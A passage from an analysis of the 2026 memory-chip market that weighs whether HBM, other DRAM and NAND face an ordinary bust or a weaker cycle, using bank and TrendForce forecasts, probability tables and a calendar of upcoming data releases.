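One supplier's HBM may also be easier to replace with another's than the first view suggests. Zhang reports Counterpoint figures showing that Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 21 to 33 per cent between the first and second quarters of 2026, while SK Hynix's fell from 58 to 50 per cent. Customers can evidently move large orders between suppliers within a few months, though some of the shift may reflect which products were ready. Once all three makers have enough approved HBM, customers will be able to bargain over price.

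The contracts leave up to half of output exposed. Goldman estimates that ordinary DRAM prices would have to fall at least 32 to 54 per cent below its main forecast before customers had a real financial reason to default. Based on its 2028 forecast, prices would then be roughly half to three-quarters of their mid-2026 level. Micron's customers would probably default only after a larger fall, but a fall of half would be no worse than in past slumps.

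Banks also have an interest in how clients react, because they earn commissions when clients trade, whichever way prices move, and a dramatic warning attracts attention. Morgan Stanley's mistaken HBM call in 2024 is a reason not to rely on its timing. Goldman still recommended buying both South Korean makers' shares. Even after its cuts, its target prices of 350,000 won for Samsung and 2 million won for SK Hynix were nearly double the closing prices on 23 November.

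Investors were already more pessimistic than the forecasters. Goldman calculates that the two share prices implied no growth in cloud companies' capital spending in 2028 and memory prices 40 per cent below its earlier forecast. The share prices are evidence of what investors fear, but they add no information about orders or inventories.

A mild fall in DRAM prices, such as 19 per cent in 2028, would not settle the dispute, because one side would call it a downturn and the other would call it proof that the cycle has weakened. The size of the fall and what happens to contracts would be a better test.

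| Observation | Weaker cycle | Ordinary bust |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in ordinary DRAM contract prices from their peak | Less than a third | More than half |
| Contracts when prices are low | Customers take the agreed volumes at or above the floor | Makers lower the floors or postpone deliveries |
| HBM capacity if orders fall | Makers leave it idle or fill it with new orders | Makers move it to ordinary DRAM, which lowers prices further |
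| Makers' profits at the bottom | High by past standards | Close to zero or negative |

A fall of between a third and a half would leave the question open. Prices have risen so far above costs that they could halve without causing losses, so the case for a weaker cycle is stronger on profits. But the case for an ordinary bust is stronger on timing, because neither contracts nor HBM prevents new fabs and Chinese supply from pushing prices down in 2028.

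Creditors and shareholders could reach opposite conclusions from the same slump. Korea Investors Service, a rating firm, expects Samsung and SK Hynix to earn nearly 200 trillion won in combined operating profit in 2027 even if AI investment slows. That would be ample to repay debt, but shareholders would see a steep fall in profit, since the two companies earned more than 180 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

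### Verdict by product

The three products are at different points in the cycle. The chances in the table are judgements, because the tripwires have too little history for a precise calculation.

| Product | Phase on 5 December 2026 | Most likely turn to surplus | Chance of a surplus by the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | Shortage | 2028 or later | 10% |
| Other DRAM | Shortage, with slower price growth | First half of 2028 | 25% |
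| NAND | Near the end of a shortage | First half of 2027 | 85% |

HBM is the most secure because SK Hynix and Samsung have already sold their 2027 output. Goldman expects the HBM market to grow from $60 billion in 2026 to $200 billion in 2027. TrendForce's forecasts of 50 to 60 per cent more bits and prices 70 to 140 per cent higher would give $153–230 billion, a range that includes Goldman's figure. Goldman expects growth of only 18 per cent in 2028, to $237 billion. If the number of bits grew by 40 per cent that year, the average price per bit would have to fall by about 15 per cent.

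The estimate for other DRAM starts from the earlier figure of a 20 per cent chance of a turn within a year. Slower price growth raises it, but a spot price above the contract price roughly offsets that. TrendForce's pessimistic case, in which prices start to fall in the last quarter of 2027, justifies a slightly higher estimate. A surplus is more likely than not by the end of 2028, because Goldman's forecast shortage is only 1.2 per cent and a small error in the demand forecast could erase it.

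NAND spot prices are falling, some customers hold large stocks, and supply is growing rapidly. Smartphones and notebooks account for nearly 40 per cent of NAND demand in bits, and their makers are expected to fit less storage in each device. TrendForce has said that faster adoption of AI agents could absorb some of the extra supply, which is the main reason the estimated chance of a surplus is not higher.

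The next releases will test these judgements. The list of reports beside TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) shows monthly contract prices coming out on the last day of the month and the forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026 on 24 September. The dates below follow that pattern and the companies' usual reporting schedules.

| Expected date | Release | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
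| Second half of December 2026 | Micron's quarterly results | DRAM: lower contract floors or postponed equipment would bring the turn closer |
| Late December | TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter | NAND: a forecast rise in prices would delay the surplus. DRAM: growth below 5% would be an early warning |
| Late January 2027 | Cloud companies' results and spending plans | DRAM and HBM: cuts by two of the largest companies, after allowing for cheaper memory, would signal a surplus within two quarters |
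| Late January | SK Hynix's and Samsung's results | HBM: unsold 2027 output would contradict the claim that it is sold out |
| End of March | TrendForce's contract prices | NAND: higher prices than in December would count against a surplus |
| Late September | TrendForce's forecast for the fourth quarter | DRAM: a forecast fall would match its pessimistic case |
| Late December | TrendForce's forecast for the first quarter of 2028 | DRAM: another rise would count against its base case |

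Unlike a fall in NAND prices in early 2027, a second round of Chinese DRAM price cuts would be a new warning about DRAM, especially if North American companies did not buy the chips.
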